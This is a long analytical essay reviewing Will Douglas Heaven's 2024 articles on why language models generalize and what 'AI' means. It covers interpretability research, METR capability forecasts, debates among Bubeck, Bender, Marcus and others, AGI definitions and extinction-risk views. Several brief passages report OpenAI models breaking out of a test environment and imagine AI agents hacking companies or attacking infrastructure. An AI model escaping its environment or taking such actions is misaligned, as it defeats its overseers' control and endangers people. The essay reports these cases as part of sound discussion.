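where n is the number of training examples and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the trained model. Suppose there are a million examples and δ is 0.05. If the model compresses to 100,000 bits, its error on new cases is at most 19 percentage points above its training error. At 10,000 bits the gap is at most 6 points. A model that has memorised a million random labels from ten categories needs about 3.3 million bits, and the formula then allows a gap of more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. So the formula separates learning from memorising even when both models have the same number of parameters. Researchers have used guarantees like this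 to show that a network with millions of parameters gets at most 16.6% of a standard set of images wrong.

Wilson and Belkin agree more than the title suggests. Both think big models work because they end up with simple solutions, though Wilson doesn't find this surprising. He also says that deep learning isn't fully understood. The guarantee applies to a model that is already trained and compressed. It doesn't explain why bigger networks tend to end up with more compressible solutions, which Wilson calls a fascinating open question. One clue is that when researchers picked parameters at random until they fit the training data, the resulting networks still generalized competitively. This suggests that most settings that fit the training data also generalize well.

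The formula's guarantee also holds only if new cases come from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover a model that learns to solve maths problems in English, reads some French literature, and can then solve maths problems in French. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who worked on *Deep Double Descent*, told Heaven that this ability is the real magic.

Heaven was right that nobody knows exactly why these models generalize, though partial explanations exist. The claim that they defy statistics has held up badly.

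### What the models compute

Later research into how a model works internally makes Barak's example easier to explain. In 2024 Anthropic found recognisable concepts inside Claude 3, and in March 2025 it published two papers on how such concepts lead to one another between a prompt and an answer. Willison describes the result as a graph of the intermediate steps. Heaven covered the work in *Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings of a large language model* (2025). When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, Claude used the same components for smallness and for opposites each time, and picked the language only when it replied. If a model stores ideas in a form that doesn't depend on the language, it can use in French what it learned in English. This doesn't explain why training produces such a form.

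The researchers also asked Claude to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They expected it to choose its words one by one and look for a rhyme at the end of the line. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Claude was already considering words that rhyme with "grab it" at the line break, before it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" concept, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead, which is good evidence that the concept was influencing what Claude wrote. Claude produces one token at a time, but training it to predict the next word has taught it to prepare for later ones.

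These results come from a few short prompts. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on simple prompts, and people needed hours to understand how the model processed a few dozen words. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes two further obstacles. Models sometimes use different procedures for slight variations of the same task, so an explanation of one prompt may not apply to another. They can also contain many separate clusters of components that do the same job. If a researcher switches off one cluster and nothing changes, it may still matter, because another has taken over.

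In January 2026 Heaven returned to the subject with *Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens*. As TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* explains, the researchers in it study models as a biologist or neuroscientist might, rather than as mathematical objects. The comparison suits the Anthropic experiments, where researchers watched the parts of a model and interfered with them without a general theory. But they have a big advantage over biologists, because they can read every number in the model and repeat an experiment exactly. The magazine's newsletter, *The Download* (2026), introduced the article by saying of LLMs that "nobody quite understands what they are, how they work". That was still fair nearly two years after the 2024 headline, because researchers could explain some particular answers but not a whole model.

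### Which abilities come next

Langosco told Heaven that nobody would know what GPT-5 could do "until we train it and test it", and thought this would become a really big problem as models grew more powerful. Researchers have since become much better at forecasting one thing, the length of task a model can handle. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures this length by how long a skilled human would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length, mostly for software tasks, is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

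At that rate, an hour in March 2025 would have grown to about 47 hours by November 2026. The measured figure is a little over half of that, which is close given how fast it grew, especially since the tasks changed. If the trend continues, the figure will be about ten times higher in a year. Langosco's remark is therefore too pessimistic about overall ability.

It is still right about particular abilities. A forecast of how long a software task models can complete doesn't show which mathematical problems a model will help to solve. Nobody could have predicted from METR's graph that Alpöge, working with Claude, would release a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Dangerous abilities are just as specific, so a company that wants to know whether its next model can break out of a test environment has to train the model and find out, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Langosco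 may have been too optimistic about testing, since METR now finds that the abilities of finished models are getting harder to measure.

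## The July 2024 essay "What is AI?"

Four months after writing about why language models work, Heaven turned to what people mean when they call these models intelligent. *What is AI?*, published in MIT Technology Review on 10 July 2024, opens with a working definition of AI as a catchall term for technologies that make computers do things "thought to require intelligence when done by people", such as recognising faces or writing sentences. Heaven concludes that AI isn't humanlike and isn't any one technology, and calls it "an idea, a vision, a kind of wish fulfillment".

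AI obviously exists under the essay's opening definition, because computers recognise faces every day. The conclusion is about the old ambition to build a machine that thinks as people do. Most of the people Heaven interviewed were really arguing about how close large language models had come to achieving this.

### The unicorn and the rhyming proof

Sébastien Bubeck, a vice-president at Microsoft Research, used to think that language models couldn't reason. He had been giving them school problems, such as finding x and y when xy = 0, and they kept failing. GPT-4, which Microsoft got a few months before its release in March 2023, solved them straight away. Problems like these are all over the internet, so the model might have memorized the answers. Bubeck and his colleagues looked for tasks that couldn't have been in its training data, and described the results in *Sparks of Artificial General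 Intelligence* (2023).

In one test they asked GPT-4 to prove in verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Bubeck told Heaven that he and the mathematician Ronen Eldan fell off their chairs at the answer. The poem is weaker evidence than their reaction suggests, because the proof has been in textbooks since Euclid and GPT-4 may only have had to put it into rhyme. The lines Heaven quotes also assume the key step, that any finite list of primes leaves one out, though the poem may have dealt with that earlier.

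The unicorn example is better evidence. Bubeck's team had GPT-4 write code to add a horn to a cartoon unicorn drawn in LaTeX, a typesetting system that can produce pictures from written instructions. Bubeck argues that the model had to read the existing code, work out what it depicted and find where a horn belongs. Other researchers pointed out that there are online forums for drawing animals in LaTeX. Bubeck replied that his team knew this and had searched the internet for every query in the paper. Forum examples might explain how GPT-4 could draw a unicorn from scratch, but they don't easily explain how it put a horn in the right place on a drawing it had just been given.

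The more serious complaint was that nobody else could check Bubeck's results, because he had used a version of GPT-4 that only OpenAI and Microsoft had. The public version came with extra restrictions. One group tried a similar test in another programming language and got a passable unicorn from the public model, but the model couldn't flip the picture or turn it by 90 degrees. Bubeck and his colleagues conceded in the paper that their approach wasn't rigorous, and Microsoft was selling products built on GPT-4. Memorization also seems to have inflated GPT-4's results on other tests. In "Jagged Intelligence," published in *The Yale Review* in June 2026, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.

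Bubeck told Heaven that nobody had given him a convincing argument that the unicorn wasn't real reasoning. But Bubeck had made the claim, so it was his job to rule out the alternatives. In 2023, the paper's title went well beyond its evidence. The case for reasoning no longer depends on the unicorn, given the mathematics that language models have done since.

### The octopus

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, thinks no amount of fluent output shows understanding. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text learns the form of a language but never its meaning. They define meaning as the words plus the reason somebody used them, such as to warn, joke or flirt.

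Heaven retells their thought experiment. Two people stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English, but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, listens in until it can guess which words follow which. Then it breaks the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. The deception works until the islander invents a coconut catapult and wants her supposed neighbour to make a copy and report back. Since the octopus doesn't know what any of the words refer to, the best it can do is something like "Okay, cool idea!" When a bear attacks her and she calls for help, the octopus can't help her.

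The octopus story is convincing evidence that a listener can feel understood by something that understands nothing, because she supplies the meaning herself. It works less well as a forecast. The octopus has heard only two people's messages, whereas a language model is trained on a large part of the internet, including plenty about catapults and bears, and can give sensible advice on both. Bender and Koller could reply that the advice is still only form, since the model has no experience of bears. But in their original argument the lack of meaning was supposed to explain an obvious failure, and in this reply it is compatible with success. Many current models also learn from images and from the results of running code, so an argument about training on text alone doesn't directly cover them.

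Bender's other well-known paper, on "stochastic parrots", depends much less on this. She, Timnit Gebru and their coauthors used the phrase for a system that stitches together likely sequences of words "without any reference to meaning", but they wrote mostly about harms that would remain even if the system did understand something: the computing costs of large models, the environmental damage they do, the abusive language they pick up, and their ability to fool people. Google's managers disliked the paper, and in the conflict that followed Gebru and Margaret Mitchell lost their jobs leading the company's AI ethics team.

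Heaven puts Gary Marcus in the same anti-hype lobby as Bender, but Marcus thinks machines as capable as people will probably arrive this century, after "a breakthrough or two or four". He objects to how researchers are trying to build them. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that neural networks can't reason by themselves, and he told Heaven that brains come with built-in structure that guides learning, so a machine shouldn't have to learn everything from scratch. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent deep learning, said in 2020 that it would be able to do everything. Bender rejects a basic assumption that Marcus and Hinton largely share, that the brain is a kind of computer. In her encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she quotes Marcus calling the brain "a biological computer" and treats this as a metaphor of our time, much as Descartes described nerves in terms of hydraulic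 machinery.

### Waiting for evidence

Ellie Pavlick, who studies neural networks at Brown University, complained to Heaven that most people try to "armchair" the question, arguing without looking inside a model. When her team looked inside one, they found that it used the same encoding to get from France to Paris as from Poland to Warsaw. Heaven said that almost sounded smart. "No, it's literally a lookup table," she replied. It struck her that the model had learned the table by itself.

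Chris Olah of Anthropic also preferred to wait, though he had a hunch that models track "pretty sophisticated ideas" and found the results hard to reconcile with the extreme version of the parrot view. His colleagues had just identified patterns inside Claude 3 that became active in text about deception, flattery, security flaws or the pursuit of power. Olah admitted that they didn't know what the model did with these patterns. A pattern that responds to text about deception isn't evidence that the model deceives anyone. To learn what a pattern does, researchers have to change it and see how the answer changes, as Anthropic later did with the word "rabbit" in an experiment on rhyming.

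### Is behaviour enough?

Bubeck had stopped trying to work out what happens inside models and judged them by what they did. Bender thinks judging them this way is how people get fooled, and the disagreement is older than the term "AI".

In 1950 Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from another room, and one of them tries to mislead the questioner about which is which. Turing put a machine in the deceiver's place and asked whether the questioner would be wrong as often. Heaven describes a simpler version, in which the questioner has to tell a human from a computer, but in both versions the questioner judges the machine only by its answers.

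Two years later Turing discussed the idea on BBC radio with the mathematician Maxwell Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Newman said it would be easy to make a computer print "I don't like this new program", but that this would be a trick. Jefferson wanted a computer that printed it because it didn't like the new program. Turing thought looking for the cause wouldn't help. He said that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they stop calling it thinking and regard it as "unimaginative donkey work". One might therefore be tempted, he said, to define thinking as whatever mental processes we don't understand.

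Pavlick's answer to Heaven is a small example of what Turing had noticed. The model's handling of capitals looked clever until she knew how it worked. Turing's tempting definition can't be what anyone wants "intelligence" to mean, because every success in interpretability would then make models less intelligent.

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best argument for Jefferson's side in 1981. He imagined a machine whose programmers had typed in an answer to every possible question. The machine looks up each question and prints the stored reply. Its conversation seems intelligent, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. If Block is right, two machines can behave identically while only one is intelligent, so behaviour alone can't show whether a machine is intelligent.

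This is a point about logic, and nobody could build the machine. If a questioner had only ten sensible choices for each next word, a hundred words of questions could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the table would need a reply for each. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and GPT-3 had fewer than 2 × 10¹¹ parameters. A language model therefore can't hold conversations in general the way Block's machine does. It has to build most of its answers from parts it reuses. Even Pavlick's table reuses parts a little, since one encoding serves for several countries.

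That still doesn't make the model intelligent. Block ruled out one way of producing good answers but gave no test for the others, and a model could rely on a patchwork of small tables and shortcuts. His remark about the programmers also doesn't fit a learned table well, because nobody at the company typed in the answer "Warsaw". People also learn capitals from books that others wrote, so a sceptic can't disqualify the model just by crediting the intelligence to the people who wrote the training text.

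The process also matters for a practical reason. Block's machine answers every question well by definition, but real models are tested on only a sample of questions, and how they got those right affects how they answer the rest. The Yale Review essay describes a network that was very accurate in tests at spotting malignant skin lesions, partly because photographs of malignant ones more often had a ruler in them. It would have been less reliable for a doctor who photographed lesions without a ruler.

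### A name for a grant application

The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a funding application for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College. Some of his colleagues disliked the term. Arthur Samuel thought "artificial" sounded phony, Claude Shannon preferred "automata studies", and Herbert Simon and Allen Newell kept using "complex information processing" for years. Bender adds that McCarthy and his coauthors wanted to distance themselves from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, a neighbouring field, and needed a name that could cover a mix of problems. When critical reports led to funding cuts in the United States and Britain in the 1960s and 1970s, many researchers dropped the name.

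The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has a similar history. Heaven uses it for a hypothetical technology that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people. He credits the term to Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, who told him, "I didn't have an especially clear definition." Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports several attempts to define AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A test often attributed to Steve Wozniak requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale running from "No AI" through "Emerging" and "Competent" to "Superhuman", with separate ratings for narrow and general systems. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, a leaked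 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set the threshold at $100 billion in profit.

These definitions can't all describe the same thing. ChatGPT was already "emerging AGI" on the DeepMind scale in 2023, but it couldn't make coffee. A company could reach $100 billion in profit with a fairly ordinary model and a very good advertising business. Like Turing, the DeepMind researchers deliberately focused on what systems do and ignored how they do it, but they didn't specify which tasks to use. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial, because different problems need different abilities, some of which interfere with each other.

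### The TESCREAL argument

Late in the essay, Heaven introduces TESCREAL, an acronym from Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres that stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements' interests range from enhancing the human body to protecting the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap, that they help explain why companies are racing to build AGI, and that several have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They think the money and attention will mostly benefit people who are Western and white, at the expense of billions who aren't. Heaven concedes that few people would embrace all seven. He quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as an example of the mindset, but he doesn't quote anyone who answers Gebru and Torres's charges.

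Ozy Brennan replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan objects that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a single movement, misunderstand some of them, and take thought experiments out of context. The first objection seems right. Andreessen calls developing AI a moral obligation, while Hinton warns that it may end in catastrophe, so a label that covers both is no help in predicting what either will do about regulation. The origins of a belief also don't show whether it is true, and whether a model is dangerous doesn't depend on where its makers got their ideas. Gebru and Torres make a stronger case when they ask who is harmed by the AI race and who benefits, a question that doesn't depend on the acronym.

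Heaven also describes talk of doom as partly spin, quoting the researcher Kanta Dihal, who says that claiming to have built a superintelligence is good for sales. That explanation fits some chief executives better than it fits their staff. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Both may be wrong about the risk, but a sales motive doesn't easily explain Coxon's resignation.

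### Replies to the essay's question

The physicist Robert Logan took up Heaven's question that autumn in *What is AI?* (Logan, 2024), which defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals that one desires. Logan argues that desires require emotions, which computers lack, so computers have no intelligence. In his view, AI is a tool, and the intelligence belongs to the people who build it and choose the problems. The conclusion follows, but the definition already contains nearly all of it, and Logan doesn't apply that definition consistently. He says that a bacterium is more intelligent than an AI device because living things are to some degree aware of their own existence, but by his definition bacteria also lack intelligence unless they have emotions. His assurance that AI devices "operate at the will of their programmers/users" is also less convincing now that OpenAI's models have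 broken out of a test environment.

Bender goes further than Heaven and denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies. People use the term for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, transcribe speech and match faces, and she says that lumping these together creates the illusion of one thing that can learn anything. In her view, people are charmed by chatbots and extend that impression to the other programs. She traces the charm to ELIZA, a 1966 program that turned a statement such as "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender argues that people have to imagine a mind behind any sentence to make sense of it, even when there isn't one.

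Bender is right that a chess engine and a protein model are separate systems, but her list also separates translation from text generation. A single language model now does both, along with programming and mathematics, so "purpose-built" describes it poorly. Her warnings about responsibility are more persuasive. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. If those decisions need judgment, Bender writes, the officials are shirking a duty voters gave them, and calling the software intelligent makes that easier.

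Mitchell also blames the name, which she calls AI's "original sin". In The Yale Review she describes AI's abilities as "jagged". A person who can do advanced mathematics can also do sums, but an AI's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at another. Her example is a problem about Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, though five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 190, regardless of the size of those five. In 2025 Apple researchers reported that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse. Newer models may well ignore the small kiwis, but the test shows that a model can score well on a benchmark and still have a silly weakness.

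Mitchell says some scholars prefer instead to think of language models as a cultural technology, like writing or the library, that gives people access to what others have worked out. The choice of metaphor affects arguments about copyright. Microsoft's Satya Nadella has defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks, an argument nobody would make for a library. Heaven had been suspicious when Mustafa Suleyman, also of Microsoft, called AI "a new kind of digital species". The library comparison is a useful corrective to that, and it suits a chatbot answering questions fairly well. It suits an AI agent much less, because an agent can take actions that a library can't, such as breaking into another company's computers.

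### What Heaven has said since

In October 2025 Heaven turned from AI to AGI. Heaven (2025) wrote in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* that a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "is not a technology" but a dream, "unmoored from reality". This repeats the 2024 essay's point about "wish fulfillment" in harsher terms. No machine can do everything, but a year after the article, models were handling software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, and the people predicting AGI looked much less like conspiracy theorists. In December 2025, in a published exchange with Tim Bradshaw of the Financial Times, Heaven's forecast for life in 2030 was "same but different".

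By September 2026 he was taking some of the dangers more seriously. Readers had asked Heaven and his colleague Grace Huckins whether AI would kill them, and the magazine's Japanese edition published the replies in *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* (2026). Huckins thought it unlikely that AI would kill everyone, but found the doomers' predictions about AI's abilities and behaviour uncomfortably accurate so far. The other reply, evidently Heaven's, ruled out AI killing everyone but put the risk to any one person above zero. It described an attack on vital infrastructure by a swarm of AI agents as less far-fetched than it used to be, and an AI-designed disease or a collapse of the world economy as possible but unlikely.

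Heaven has changed his mind about what these systems might do, but hardly at all about what they are. The two views are consistent, because a swarm of agents doesn't have to be humanlike, or even intelligent, to take down a power grid. But his objection that AGI is a dream does little to address the risk of extinction, which also depends on what machines can do and whether people can stop them.
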